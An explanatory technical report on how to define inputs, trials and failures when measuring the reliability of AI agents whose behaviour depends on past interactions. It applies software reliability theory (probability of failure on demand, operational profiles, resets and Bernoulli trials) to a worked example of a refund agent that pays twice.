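# Defining failures in AI systems whose behaviour depends on past interactions

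## Failures, inputs and memory in AI systems

The reliability of a program is the probability that it works without failing over a stated period or number of uses. Engineers estimate it by running the program on inputs like those it will meet in service and counting how often it fails. This is easiest when the program handles each input independently of earlier ones, because each failure can then be traced to one input. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Many agents do not handle each input independently. Some keep conversations, notes and files from one task to the next, so their response to a message can depend on anything that came before it.

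Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles refunds. The agent can read orders, send payments and write notes for itself, and those notes are its only record of past refunds. The shop allows one refund per order. On Monday a customer writes "refund order 17". The order qualifies, and the agent correctly pays £40. On Thursday the customer, who has not yet seen the money, sends the same message again. Paying is now wrong, although neither the message nor the model has changed. Judging whether the agent handles "refund order 17" correctly therefore requires knowing what happened earlier in the week.

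A system's state is whatever it retains that can change how it handles the next input. Its interaction history is the ordered series of inputs, actions and outputs from a stated starting point to the present (many papers call this a "trajectory"). History changes what the refund agent should do on Thursday, because the shop already paid on Monday. It may also change what the agent does, if the agent kept a note of Monday's payment. A system can fail because of its history even when it retains none of it. An agent without notes would pay on both days, and the Thursday payment would be wrong.

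### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary for describing failures in computing systems goes back to a committee that two professional bodies in fault-tolerant computing set up in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives its mature form. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a later failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error.

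Suppose the refund agent's software writes the note "order 17 refunded" once the payment service confirms, and gives up on the note if confirmation takes longer than ten seconds. That rule is the fault. On Monday the confirmation comes late, so the money goes out and the note never appears. The missing note is the error. At this point nobody has lost anything. On Thursday the agent finds no note and pays again, and the second £40 is the failure. From Monday to Thursday the error is latent: the state is wrong and has not yet produced a failure. (Avižienis and colleagues use "latent" slightly differently, for an error that nobody has detected. A monitor that flagged the missing note on Tuesday would end the latency in their sense but not in this one.)

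Many errors never cause a failure. The missing note, for example, is harmless if the customer never writes again. Avižienis and colleagues give two general reasons. Redundancy may catch the problem, as a payment service that rejects duplicates would here, or the system may never use the wrong part of its state or may overwrite it first. They also hold that most of the faults left in large and complex software depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which makes them very hard to reproduce. They were writing about conventional programs, so the refund agent's problem is not new, though an agent that writes its own notes in free text has many more states that can be wrong.

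Faults are hard to count. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, point out that the concept of a fault only has meaning after somebody has fixed it, because different people will repair the same failure in different ways. One engineer would lengthen the ten-second limit, while another would make the payment service refuse a second refund, and both would say they had found the bug. Failures are easier to count, provided somebody can recognise one.

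The oracle is the person or program that decides whether a trial succeeded. A trial is a unit of execution with a defined start, a defined end and a verdict. Strigini and Littlewood warn that real oracles make mistakes in both directions, rejecting correct behaviour and accepting incorrect behaviour. An oracle for the refund agent could easily make the second mistake. If it reads only Thursday's message and reply, it will find a polite customer and a prompt payment, and will wrongly accept the agent's behaviour.

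### The probability of failure on demand

Strigini and Littlewood argue that probability applies to software failures, even though software does not wear out and a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time. The sequence of failures is unpredictable because nobody knows which inputs will come next or which untried inputs would cause a failure.

Their model works as follows. An input case is everything that affects the outcome of one trial. Each possible input case either always leads to acceptable output or does not, which only makes sense if the definition of the input takes in every relevant fact about the environment and the internal state. The operational profile is the set of probabilities with which the input cases arise in real use. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is then the chance that a trial drawn from the profile fails:

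$$\text{pfd} = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of input case $x$ in service and $f(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if it does not.

The message "refund order 17", taken alone, cannot serve as $x$. Its $f(x)$ would have to be 0 on Monday and 1 on Thursday.

This is easy to overlook because most language-model agents also pick their words partly at random, so the same message in the same state can lead to different actions. One can include the random draw in the model as another variable in the input case, or let $f(x)$ be a probability between 0 and 1. But this randomness is separate from the effect of history. A tester could replay Monday's message from Monday's state ten thousand times, estimate the effect of the random draw very accurately, and never see the double payment.

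The effect on a reliability figure can be large. Suppose one refund request in fifty repeats an earlier one, and the agent pays every time. Its pfd in service is 0.02. If a tester copies real messages from the shop's mailbox in the right proportions but attaches each to a fresh order, the measured pfd will be zero however long the test runs, because no request in the test repeats an earlier one. Strigini and Littlewood note that a wrong operational profile can in theory push an estimate to any value between 0 and 1. They add that there was too little experience to say in advance which approximations are safe. They also report that some authors expect realistic mistakes to do little damage, but the mistake in the refund test is realistic and hides every failure.

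### Per demand or per hour

A pfd suits a system that waits for requests and answers them. For systems that run continuously, the natural measure is a failure rate, such as failures per hour of operation. Strigini and Littlewood advise choosing the measure of time against which the failure rate stays roughly constant. If failures depend on requests and not on how long the system runs, the process resembles a series of dice throws, and one should count requests. If exposure over time matters, one should count hours, preferably hours of execution, since a program cannot fail when it is not running.

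IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions in electronic systems, has one table for functions with infrequent demands and another for functions in frequent or continuous use. The book chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* includes both. For functions with infrequent demands, the strictest of the four levels requires an average probability of dangerous failure on demand between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the loosest requires one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the strictest level allows between one dangerous failure per billion hours and one per 100 million hours, and the loosest allows between one per million hours and one per 100,000 hours. Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High Demand Or Continuous Mode Of Operation?* quotes a wording of the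 standard, perhaps an older one, that sets the limit for infrequent demands at one a year.

That rule would put a refund agent with 200 requests a day in the per-hour table. But the agent is not a safety function, and its failures occur when it handles requests, so the pfd is the better measure. Converting between the two measures requires knowing how often requests arrive. With a pfd of 0.001 and 200 requests a day, the agent fails 0.2 times a day on average, or once every five days. If the agent also searched the records each night for overdue refunds and paid them without being asked, some of its failures would not be tied to a request, and the shop would want a rate per hour as well. Strigini and Littlewood give the comparable example of nuclear reactor systems that both control the plant continuously and protect it on demand, and so need both kinds of target.

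PFDavg and pfd are easily confused. The standard uses PFDavg, the average share of time in which a function is unable to respond. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that this differs from the pfd, the chance that a response is wrong. An agent that replies instantly but pays the wrong person has a very low PFDavg. The pfd is the measure that matters for the systems in this report.

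The same chapter explicitly assumes that demands arrive far enough apart for the software to reinitialise between them. The pfd then stays constant from one demand to the next because the same program handles each demand from the same starting state.

### Programs that keep nothing, and programs that do

A function that computes an arcsine is the pure case of a program that keeps nothing. It receives a number, returns a number and ends, and yesterday's calls make no difference to today's. With $x$ for the input and $y$ for the output, one can write $y = F(x)$. (Even this is a slight idealisation. Strigini and Littlewood mention the queue of other jobs on the computer, and memory contents that earlier programs left behind, as things that can alter the result of a program that looks self-contained.)

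A program with memory produces two things at each step, an output and a new state:

$$(y_t,\; s_{t+1}) = F(s_t,\; x_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state when input $x_t$ arrives. Each state depends on the previous state and input, so the output $y_t$ depends on the starting state $s_1$, every input from $x_1$ to $x_t$, and the order of those inputs. For the refund agent, Monday's message helps determine Thursday's payment. Some of the state may also lie outside the program, for instance in the shop's bank account.

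*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction among current AI agents. In the usual design, which the paper calls episodic, an agent takes a task, calls some tools, answers and resets. Anyone arguing that such an agent is safe can consider one episode at a time. If the prompt is clean and the agent has permission for its tool calls, they don't need to consider earlier episodes. An always-on agent is one whose behaviour depends on state from before the current task. Despite the name, it need not run continuously. An agent that runs for one minute a week and reads its old notes is always-on in this sense, and so is the refund agent.

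When an agent rewrites its own memory, errors can accumulate and persist, because a wrong answer can be stored and a later answer can build on it. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* from the structure of such systems, but experiments are needed to show how often it happens. They also claim that in a system that only looks things up in a fixed store, an error stays within a single retrieval. That seems too generous to fixed stores, because a wrong document will affect every query that retrieves it.

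### Where an agent keeps its state

"Memory" is too narrow a word for what can carry over. Ding and colleagues count retrievable memories as only one part of persistent state, alongside lists of unfinished tasks, permissions, login credentials, audit records and the conditions that trigger an agent to act unprompted. Sorted by where it sits, the state of an agent like the one in the shop comes to roughly this:

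- The conversation context, meaning the text that the model receives each time it runs: the messages so far, its own replies and the results of its tool calls. If Monday's exchange is still in there on Thursday, the model has the payment in front of it.
- Summaries of earlier context. When a conversation gets too long, the surrounding software can replace the older part with a shorter account. Ding and colleagues warn that condensing can drop the very identifier or date that a later action needs and still leave a summary that scores well on general recall. "The customer asked about a refund" is accurate and useless. Repeated summarising can also distort facts by degrees, which Lam and colleagues call semantic drift.
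- Stored memory, which later conversations can draw on: notes, preferences, and procedures that worked before.
- Files, records and accounts that the agent has changed, including access it has gained. A saved credential may go on opening an account long after the user meant it to lapse.
- Caches, which are saved results that spare the system from repeating work. A cache of the model's intermediate calculations is meant to affect only speed and cost. A cached copy of the refund notes from Monday morning is another matter, because it shows order 17 as unpaid.
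- The model's weights, the numbers that training sets. An agent does not normally alter these while it works, but its developer may train a later version on what passed through it.

Testers need to be able to restore a system's persistent state to what it was, but research has relatively neglected this. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works on persistent state and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving it than to governing, recovering or giving it up. They describe rollback as the rarest capability of all. They call their collection a scoped map and not a census, so the proportions are rough.

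### What common operations clear

A reset returns a system to a defined starting state, while a partial reset clears only some of the state. Nearly everything that users think of as starting over is a partial reset. The table shows this for ChatGPT and the coding agent Claude Code, as their developers described them in October 2026. The information on ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and the information on Claude Code comes from Anthropic's documentation on checkpoints, which are saved points a user can return to.

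| Operation | What it clears | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a new chat | The earlier conversation, from the text in front of the model | ChatGPT: saved memories, past chats, library files and connected apps, any of which may shape the new chat. Claude Code: the old conversation, which the user can resume |
| Summarising the context | The full wording of earlier messages, from the text in front of the model | Claude Code: the summary, the original messages in the session transcript, and all files on disk |
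| Deleting a stored memory | ChatGPT: that entry, as a source for later chats | ChatGPT: the chat it came from, copies in files and connected apps, and possibly a log of the entry for up to 30 days |
| Restoring the workspace | Claude Code: edits that its own file-editing tools made after the chosen point, and the later conversation if the user asks for that too | Claude Code: changes by shell commands, most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts), and most edits from outside the session |
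| Redeploying the software (unchecked) | Probably whatever the old process held only in working memory | Probably databases, files and stored memory |
| **None of the five clears** | | **Payments made, messages sent, and other effects on the outside world** |

The row on redeploying is based on general engineering practice, not on any developer's documentation, and the answer will vary with how a company hosts its agent. Caches were not checked for any row. As for weights, OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models when a setting permits it. Users can turn the setting off, but doing so does not remove what a model has already learned.

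A new chat in ChatGPT is a poor starting point for a repeatable test, at least when memory is on. A temporary chat is closer to a clean start. Before it begins, the user can choose to exclude existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. It creates no new memories, though OpenAI may still use some safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations. But saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular chat, which memory may then use, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

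Deleting a saved memory may not remove the fact it records from the system. To remove a fact, OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first mentioned it, and to remove the fact from every other source. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. Deletions can also take time to spread through the system, so a tester who deletes a memory and immediately starts the next trial may not know what state the system was in when that trial began.

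The gaps in restoring a workspace are different because they depend on how the agent made a change. A user can undo an edit that Claude Code makes with its editing tool, but the restore function does not track a change made to the same file with a shell command. The same limit applies to agents that other developers build with Anthropic's toolkit. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* explains that the function tracks changes made with three named editing tools, but none made through the shell.

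A partial reset can even create an error. Suppose that this time the refund agent did write its note on Monday, and that on Wednesday an engineer working on an unrelated problem resets the agent's files to their state on Monday morning. The reset deletes the note but does not reverse the £40 payment. The agent's records were accurate before the reset but now omit the refund, so Thursday's message will trigger a second payment, even though the software had worked correctly all week.

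### One input, one trial, one failure

When an AI agent's behaviour depends on its history, an input, a trial and a failure can each be defined in several ways. On Thursday the input might be the customer's message, the message together with the agent's notes, or everything the agent has received since Monday. The trial might be one turn (a single exchange), one task (all the work on order 17), one session (all the work between two clearings of the conversation), or everything from one reset to the next. The failure might be the second payment, or the lost note that made the payment inevitable once the customer wrote again. If one lost file leads to ten double payments in an afternoon, the shop could count ten failures or one. These choices change the measured failure rate. If a log of 1,000 messages in 50 sessions contains ten double payments, all in one session, the agent fails on 1% of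 messages and in 2% of sessions. The shop can't learn from either figure alone that all ten double payments happened in one session.

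## What counts as one input when a system remembers

The message "refund order 17" is not a full input case, so a tester has to add facts to it until the same input case always gets the same verdict. Strigini and Littlewood explain how to do this for conventional programs. Most of their method also applies to agents, but it needs extending because language models' outputs are partly random and users respond to those outputs.

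Strigini and Littlewood define an input case in two slightly inconsistent ways. Their glossary limits it to variables that the testers control, but elsewhere they want it to include every relevant fact. The delay before the payment service confirms a refund affects the outcome, but a tester using the real service cannot set it. Only the wider definition includes this delay and makes $f(x)$ a fixed 0 or 1. They advise treating the delay as part of the input case when trying to understand a failure, but when running tests, setting the variables one can and influencing the others indirectly, for instance by changing the load on the computer.

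### From single values to paths

For a program that receives all its input at the start, an input case is a set of values. A procedure with two arguments might receive 23 and 12, and that input case is a point on a plane. The input space is the set of all possible input cases, here a region of the plane.

Other programs receive their values at different times, and the order matters. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a vending machine that takes the buyer's choice first and the coins second, so an input case has to be an ordered list. Order also matters for the refund agent. If a customer writes "send refunds to my new card" and then "refund order 17", the money should go to the new card. If the messages arrive in the reverse order, the card change may come too late.

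Timing can matter as well. For a component that other parts of a program can call in several ways, Strigini and Littlewood would list which call was made, with what values, and how long after the previous one. They warn that an artificial sequence with the wrong timing may be impossible in actual use. In the refund example, the same two messages lead to one payment if Monday's confirmation arrives within ten seconds, and two payments if it arrives later. These cases would look the same in a log that lists only the messages.

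A control program reads the same variables over and over. Suppose it reads a temperature and a pressure once per cycle, and one trial lasts 100 cycles. The input case is

$$x = (a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, \ldots, a_{100}, b_{100})$$

where $a_t$ is the temperature and $b_t$ the pressure in cycle $t$. Writing it down takes 200 numbers, so the input space has 200 dimensions. The readings from one cycle make a point on a plane, and the whole trial is a path through 100 such points, which Strigini and Littlewood call a trajectory. If each reading could take only ten values, there would be 100 possible inputs for one cycle and $10^{200}$ for the trial.

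Most of those paths never happen. A boiler at 90 degrees in one cycle will not be at 20 degrees in the next, so a tester can't build a realistic path by drawing each cycle's readings separately, even if each reading has the right distribution on its own. For a system that runs continuously, Strigini and Littlewood prefer to think of the operational profile as a random process that generates whole paths. They often treat an entire path, or a long stretch of one, as a single input case.

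An agent's conversation is also a path, with messages and tool results in place of sensor readings, but it has no fixed number of dimensions because it can always continue for one more message. Without a limit on length, there are infinitely many input cases, and no set of tests can cover them all.

### Replaying a history or setting the state

Strigini and Littlewood describe two ways to represent an input case for a program with memory. In the first, a tester starts the program from its normal initial state and supplies the whole sequence of inputs, and that sequence is the input case. In the second, the tester sets the program's internal variables to values that earlier use might have left and supplies only the inputs that follow. The input case is then those values together with the remaining inputs.

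To replay the refund agent's history, a tester starts with empty notes and an unrefunded order, sends Monday's message, holds back the confirmation for twelve seconds, and then sends Thursday's message. To set the state, a tester records a £40 payment in the shop's account, leaves the notes empty and sends only Thursday's message. Either way, the trial ends with a £40 payment that the agent should not have made.

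The two methods agree because the state and the later inputs together determine what an ordinary program does. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, trace this to single instructions. An instruction to add 1 to $x$ changes $x$ from $A$ to $A+1$ and leaves every other variable as it was. The paper also treats an input as one more variable in memory, whose value is unknown when the program starts. The boundary between state and input is therefore partly the tester's choice. But this reasoning requires a complete description, because the later state cannot be predicted if other variables can change in unspecified ways.

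Setting the state is much quicker than replaying a long history, but it skips the step at which things went wrong. The tester learns that the agent pays twice when a note is missing, and learns nothing about how often notes go missing. Suppose that one refund request in fifty is a repeat, as before, and that one confirmation in 25 comes too late for the agent to write its note. If these are unrelated, the pfd is 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008. A tester who sets the state has to get the 0.04 from somewhere else. (The two may well be related. When the payment service is slow, the money may also arrive late, and that is when customers write again. The pfd would then be higher.)

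### When two histories are equivalent

Testers can usually check a refund without replaying a year of messages, because much of a system's history makes no difference to what happens next.

Let $h$ and $h'$ be two histories, and let a continuation $u$ be everything that arrives afterwards. The histories are equivalent if

$$P(o \mid h, u) = P(o \mid h', u) \quad \text{for every continuation } u \text{ and every outcome } o$$

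An outcome here covers both what the agent does and whether it was right to do it. (Automata theorists know a version of this without probabilities as the Myhill–Nerode relation.)

Suppose three kinds of event can happen to order 17. A customer may ask for a refund while the payment service is quick, ask for one while the service is slow, or ask about delivery. The agent keeps nothing from delivery questions. Ten events can form $3^{10}$ = 59,049 different histories, but what happens next depends only on whether the shop has paid a refund and whether the agent has a note. One history, with ten delivery questions, leaves the order without a refund or a note. Another 1,023 include at least one refund request, all made while the service was slow, and leave the order refunded without a note. The other 58,025 leave it refunded with a note. A tester can therefore describe any of the 59,049 histories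 by naming one of three classes.

| Has the shop paid? | Does the agent have a note? | Response to "refund order 17" | Verdict | Histories that end here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Pays | Correct | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Refuses | Correct | 58,025 |
| Yes | No | Pays again | Failure | 1,023 |
| No | Yes | Refuses | Failure | 0 |

None of the histories leads to the last row, but a tester who sets the state by hand could easily create it, and would then measure a failure that these events cannot produce. (In a real shop a bank might return a payment after the agent had noted it, so one should check before ruling the row out.)

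The saving carries over to the pfd. Write $f(h,u)$ for the probability that the system fails on continuation $u$ after history $h$, and $c$ for a class of equivalent histories. Then

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{h,u} p(h,u)\, f(h,u) = \sum_{c,u} p(c,u)\, f(c,u)$$

where $p(c,u)$ adds up the probabilities of all the histories in the class. The second equality holds because $f$ has the same value for every history in a class. The tester needs to know how often each class arises, and can test any one history from it. The class also serves as a state in its own right. If the same further events follow two equivalent histories, and the agent responds to them in the same way, the longer histories are equivalent too, since whatever comes next was already part of a possible continuation of the shorter ones.

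The state in an input case must include the shop's account as well as the agent's notes, even if the agent never reads the account. The agent has no note in the first or third row of the table, so it does the same thing in both, but paying is right in one and wrong in the other. Grouping histories by the agent's notes alone would therefore be a mistake. Strigini and Littlewood's glossary allows the account to be included, because it counts the state of the environment among the variables in an input case.

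A similar problem arises with Markov chains, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. In a model of a driver, "the brake pedal is fully depressed" is too coarse a state, because a driver waiting at a traffic light and a driver braking hard will probably do different things next. Splitting the state in two separates these cases, but every split makes the model larger, and with enough splits a full simulator may be the better choice.

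Engineers often assume, without noticing, that histories or settings are equivalent. Strigini and Littlewood discuss testers of telephone switches who assume that a switch's local area code has no effect on its failures, so that a few locations can represent many. The assumption greatly reduces the work, but it could be wrong if the switch handles two-digit and three-digit codes differently. Engineers can check some such assumptions by reading the design, for instance to confirm that the switch completely overwrites a piece of data at the end of each call.

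Reading the design helps less with a language model, because every message still in the conversation context enters the calculation of each new word and may shift the probabilities slightly. Two different conversations are therefore almost never exactly equivalent, so testers have to approximate. If replacing each history with a simpler one never changes the probability of failure by more than $\varepsilon$, it cannot change the pfd by more than $\varepsilon$ either.

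Checking even that takes many test runs. The book chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reproduces figures from IEC 61508 showing that it takes 3,000 demands without a failure to be 95% confident that a probability of failure is below 0.001. A tester would need that many runs for a single history with a single continuation, and equivalence is a claim about every continuation. So in practice, a tester who leaves last month's chat about delivery out of a refund test is relying mostly on judgement.

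### Randomness in the model and in the choice of inputs

*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* begins with a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, and assumes that every run starts from the same initial state. Each run is like a ball in an urn, labelled with its input and coloured white for success or black for failure. Each ball's colour is fixed, so when the program is used, the only uncertainty is which ball is drawn. The urn can also describe a system with memory if each ball is labelled with a whole input case, including the starting state and the order of events.

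With a language model, the colour itself can vary from one draw to the next. The chapter handles a random step by splitting the program into one branch for each possible result, so that an input leads to a distribution of outputs, and it notes that the number of branches can become very large. A language model makes a random choice for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. With only two plausible tokens at each of 100 steps, there would be $2^{100}$ possible replies, or about $10^{30}$. These are too many to list, so testers estimate $f(x)$ by running the same input case many times.

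Alternatively, the random draw can join the input case. Computers usually get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a program whose output looks random but which repeats exactly if it starts from the same number, called the seed. Ladkin and colleagues use such generators to show that software can be deterministic and still be unpredictable in practice. With $r$ for the seed, $f(x,r)$ is always 0 or 1, and

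$$f(x) = \sum_r p(r)\, f(x,r)$$

The pfd is the same whichever way one writes it. Recording the seed is mainly useful for reproducing a particular failure, and it may not be enough. Ladkin and colleagues note that software that is deterministic in theory can give different results on real machines, because of hardware faults or because other processors in a distributed system affect the result. They also describe calculations in which an arbitrarily small deviation eventually leads to a completely different answer. This can also happen in text generation, where a tiny numerical difference may change one word, and each later word depends on the ones before it. Testers should vary the seed during a test, because it varies in service.

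Randomness in the model and randomness in the choice of inputs call for different tests. Suppose one agent always fails on 2% of input cases and never on the rest, while another fails 2% of the time on every input case. Both have a pfd of 0.02. A customer who tries a failed case again may well get the right result from the second agent, but will never get it from the first. Now suppose a tester runs the first agent 100 times on each of ten input cases. The chance that none of the ten is a failing case is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, so the tester will probably see no failures in 1,000 runs. If the tester instead runs 1,000 different input cases once each, the chance of seeing no failures is about one in 600 million.

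In general, if a tester draws $n$ input cases independently from the operational profile and runs each $m$ times with fresh random draws, the variance of the estimated pfd is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{E}[f(x)(1-f(x))]}{nm}$$

Repeating each case more times shrinks only the second term, which comes from randomness in the model, and shrinking the first term requires more input cases. The refund agent is like the first of the two agents above, because whether it pays a refund twice depends almost entirely on whether its note is missing.

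Random variation in an agent's output can also become part of its state. After refunding an order, the agent might write the note "order 17 refunded" on one run and "dealt with the customer's request" on another. Whichever note it writes will still be there later, and the vaguer one may lead it to refund the order again. A tester who replays only the customer's messages and lets the agent answer afresh will therefore produce a different history on each run. To restore a particular history, the tester also needs the agent's original outputs and actions.

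### Users who respond to the agent

A script of customer messages fully describes what the customer contributes only if the customer would have sent the same messages whatever the agent replied. Suppose the shop replaces its agent and tests the new one on old conversations. In one conversation, the old agent asked which item the customer wanted to return, and the customer answered "the blue one". The new agent instead asks whether the customer would prefer money or store credit. The next scripted message is still "the blue one", so the rest of the test measures how the new agent handles a conversation that no customer would have.

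Strigini and Littlewood consider sensor readings recorded in an industrial plant possibly the best test inputs for a new version of its control system, as long as the new version behaves much like the old one. If the new version controls the plant differently, the plant will behave differently too, and the old readings will no longer represent the inputs the new version will receive. Similarly, new features in interactive software can change what users do.

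For control systems, they also describe testing with a simulator that reacts to the software's commands. A missile simulator applies the known laws of motion to those commands and adds wind and turbulence drawn from measured distributions. The tester specifies how the missile responds instead of choosing the sensor readings, which follow from that response and the software's commands.

One can specify a customer in the same way. Let $e_t$ be the customer's situation when the agent's reply $y_t$ arrives, including what they want, what they know and how patient they are. Then

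$$(y_t,\; s_{t+1}) = F(s_t, x_t, r_t)$$

$$(x_{t+1},\; e_{t+1}) = G(e_t, y_t, q_t)$$

where $F$ describes the agent and $G$ the customer, while $r_t$ and $q_t$ are the random draws for each. The two equations take turns. The input case consists of the agent's starting state $s_1$, the customer's starting situation $e_1$, the first message $x_1$ and the rule $G$. If the verdict is to be a plain yes or no, the random draws belong in it too. Later messages are no longer part of the input case, because the trial itself produces them. For the refund agent, an input case might read: "Order 17 is unpaid and the notes are empty. A customer asks for £40 back, and will ask again after three days if the money has not come, unless the agent has said that it takes five."

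That last clause can change the pfd. Suppose two agents both give up on the note after ten seconds, but only the second tells customers that refunds take five days. One request in 50 is a repeat with the first agent, but only one in 200 with the second, because its customers know to wait. If one confirmation in 25 is late in both cases, the first agent has a pfd of 0.0008 and the second 0.0002, although both have the same fault. A tester who replays the first agent's message log will get 0.0008 for both. The operational profile depends on which agent produced the log if input cases are lists of messages, but one profile can serve both agents if input cases describe customers and how they respond, at least until customers change their habits. Fixed scripts still work where nothing the agent does can affect its later inputs, as when it sorts a batch of emails that arrived before it started.

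Finding a realistic $G$ is difficult. Strigini and Littlewood suggest recording users, asking experts what they would do in a given situation, or having a sample of the intended users try the system. They also suggest simulating users, for example with a Markov chain in which someone editing a document moves between typing, searching and deleting. But people have different goals and styles, which are hard to capture as a statistical distribution, and testing with real users can be slow and expensive. Strigini and Littlewood note that computer game fans might take part for free, but senior executives usually cost too much.

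For an agent, a tester could have a second language model play the customer. This is cheap, and the simulated customer responds to what the agent says. But if its instructions never lead it to repeat a request, the test cannot reveal the double payment, however many conversations it includes. Strigini and Littlewood describe this as the worst case for simulators in general. The people who build a simulator may share a misunderstanding with the people who specified the software, and tests with that simulator then cannot detect the resulting fault.

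Simulators can also get the timing wrong. In one of their examples, a simulator runs slower than real time, so messages reach the software further apart than they would in real use, and the software less often has to choose between several waiting messages. A simulated customer who always waits for a reply has a similar effect. A real customer might send "refund order 17" twice within ten seconds, and the second request could reach the agent before it has written a note about the first.

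## Treating everything since the last reset as one trial

A tester can treat a path of inputs as one input case, but has to decide where the path begins and ends. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses resets as the boundaries. Everything a program receives between two resets counts as one input, which the program either handles correctly or fails.

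An annex to IEC 61508 has a table showing how much failure-free operation is needed to support each reliability claim. Ladkin and Littlewood were worried that some developers wanted to look up their total hours in the table and claim the matching level. The table is valid only for a Bernoulli process, which is a series of independent two-outcome trials with the same probability of failure, or for its continuous-time counterpart, the Poisson process. Little safety software, if any, strictly meets that condition from one call to the next, because most of it keeps some state. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the condition often does hold from one reset to the next.

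### From a reset to a probability

Call the stretch between two resets a session, even for programs that hold no conversations. The argument comes down to four premises:

- **Defined start.** The reset restores a known state, so every session begins with the same values in everything that can affect what follows.
- **Nothing from before.** The outcome of a session depends only on what the program receives after the reset.
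- **Independent sequences.** The events of one session make no sequence of inputs more or less likely in the next, and the mix of sequences stays the same over time.
- **Complete detection.** Somebody notices every failure and records no false ones.

Let $s_0$ be the restored state and $X_i$ the whole sequence of inputs in session $i$. Write $Y_i = 1$ if the session fails and $Y_i = 0$ if it does not. Then

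$$Y_i = f(s_0, X_i)$$

Since $s_0$ never changes, $Y_i$ depends on $X_i$ alone. If the sequences are independent and share one distribution, the outcomes are independent too, and each session fails with the same probability

$$p = \sum_X P(X)\, f(s_0, X)$$

The sessions therefore form a Bernoulli process. The derivation places no limits on what happens inside a session. The program may keep notes, overwrite variables, and fail at call 4,000 because of something in call 12. Complete detection matters only at the end, when somebody has to count the failures. If $S$ is the number of sessions up to and including the first failure, then

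$$P(S = k) = (1-p)^{k-1}\, p$$

and the mean of $S$ is $1/p$.

Ladkin and Littlewood consider only deterministic programs, but $X_i$ can also include a language model's random draws, as long as each session gets fresh ones. The starting state can vary too, if it is drawn independently from a fixed distribution before each session, because $X_i$ can then include it as another input.

A reset that satisfies the premises is a renewal point, a moment after which behaviour no longer depends on what came before. Strigini and Littlewood describe resetting as one way to create renewal points, provided the inputs after the reset are independent of those before it. Between resets, the chance of failure can rise or fall. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the example of an operating system a few microseconds away from an inevitable failure,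 whose chance of failing within those microseconds is 1. Just after booting, the chance is close to 0, because nobody could use a system that crashed so early. Failures in such a system do not form a Poisson process, and its hours of operation are not interchangeable.

### The feeder program

Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a second program to show that memory within a session does not rule out a Bernoulli process. Suppose a cyclic function $F$, which starts afresh at certain points, receives the inputs $E_1, E_2, \ldots, E_n$ during one cycle. A feeder program $P$ takes the whole list as a single input and passes the items to $F$ one at a time, as $F$ needs them. Together, $P$ and $F$ make a program that receives one input, starts from the same state each time and keeps nothing afterwards, which Ladkin and Littlewood call "effectively stateless". If $P$ is correct, the pair fails exactly when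 $F$ fails, so the failures of $F$, counted per cycle, also form a Bernoulli process.

The argument works even if no feeder exists, but people who test agents do build feeders, such as test harnesses that replay recorded messages to an agent. These harnesses have bugs. Ladkin and Littlewood let testers leave out the runs in which the feeder failed, provided that the testers recognise every such run and that the feeder's failures are independent of the function's. Testers must also recognise and remove the runs in which one cause, such as an explosion, disabled both the feeder and the function.

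Discarding runs is risky because a failure of the feeder can hide a failure of the function. For example, the refund agent might get stuck and keep sending the same payment order to a simulated bank until the harness runs out of memory. A tester who discards every run in which the harness crashed would then discard the agent's worst behaviour. Ladkin and Littlewood would keep such a run if the tester can reconstruct what the function received, though they warn that such runs may shift the distribution of inputs.

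If customers react to the agent, the feeder needs a rule for replying instead of a fixed list, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

One of Ladkin and Littlewood's two industrial examples is a controller that acts when a temperature rises too fast. It needs memory because a single reading does not show a rise. They split it into a part that stores timestamped temperatures and calculates the rate of rise, and a protective part that stores nothing and starts when the rate crosses a threshold. They conclude that the Bernoulli mathematics applies to the whole controller because the protective part has no memory. That seems too quick, because if the measuring part loses a reading and never triggers the protective part, the controller has failed even though the protective part has not. The feeder construction, with the whole run of temperatures as the input, covers this case better, but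 someone then has to show that old readings drop out of the memory.

The other example, a protection system in a nuclear power plant, is a clearer case. It starts from a given state, collects readings for a short time, acts, and returns to the starting state. The collection period is shorter than the gap between invocations, so nothing carries over from one invocation to the next.

*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) describes a simplified reactor-shutdown device with one input line. If the line stays high for a specified time, the device must issue a shutdown command, and it then sets all its registers and memory to zero. A trial consists of the starting state, the trigger and the output. Ladkin leaves false alarms out of these trials because a shutdown command without a trigger could come at any moment. He would model them in continuous time. The slides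 *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2016) give reactor shutdown as a case where the method works, with a target of 999 successes in 1,000 demands.

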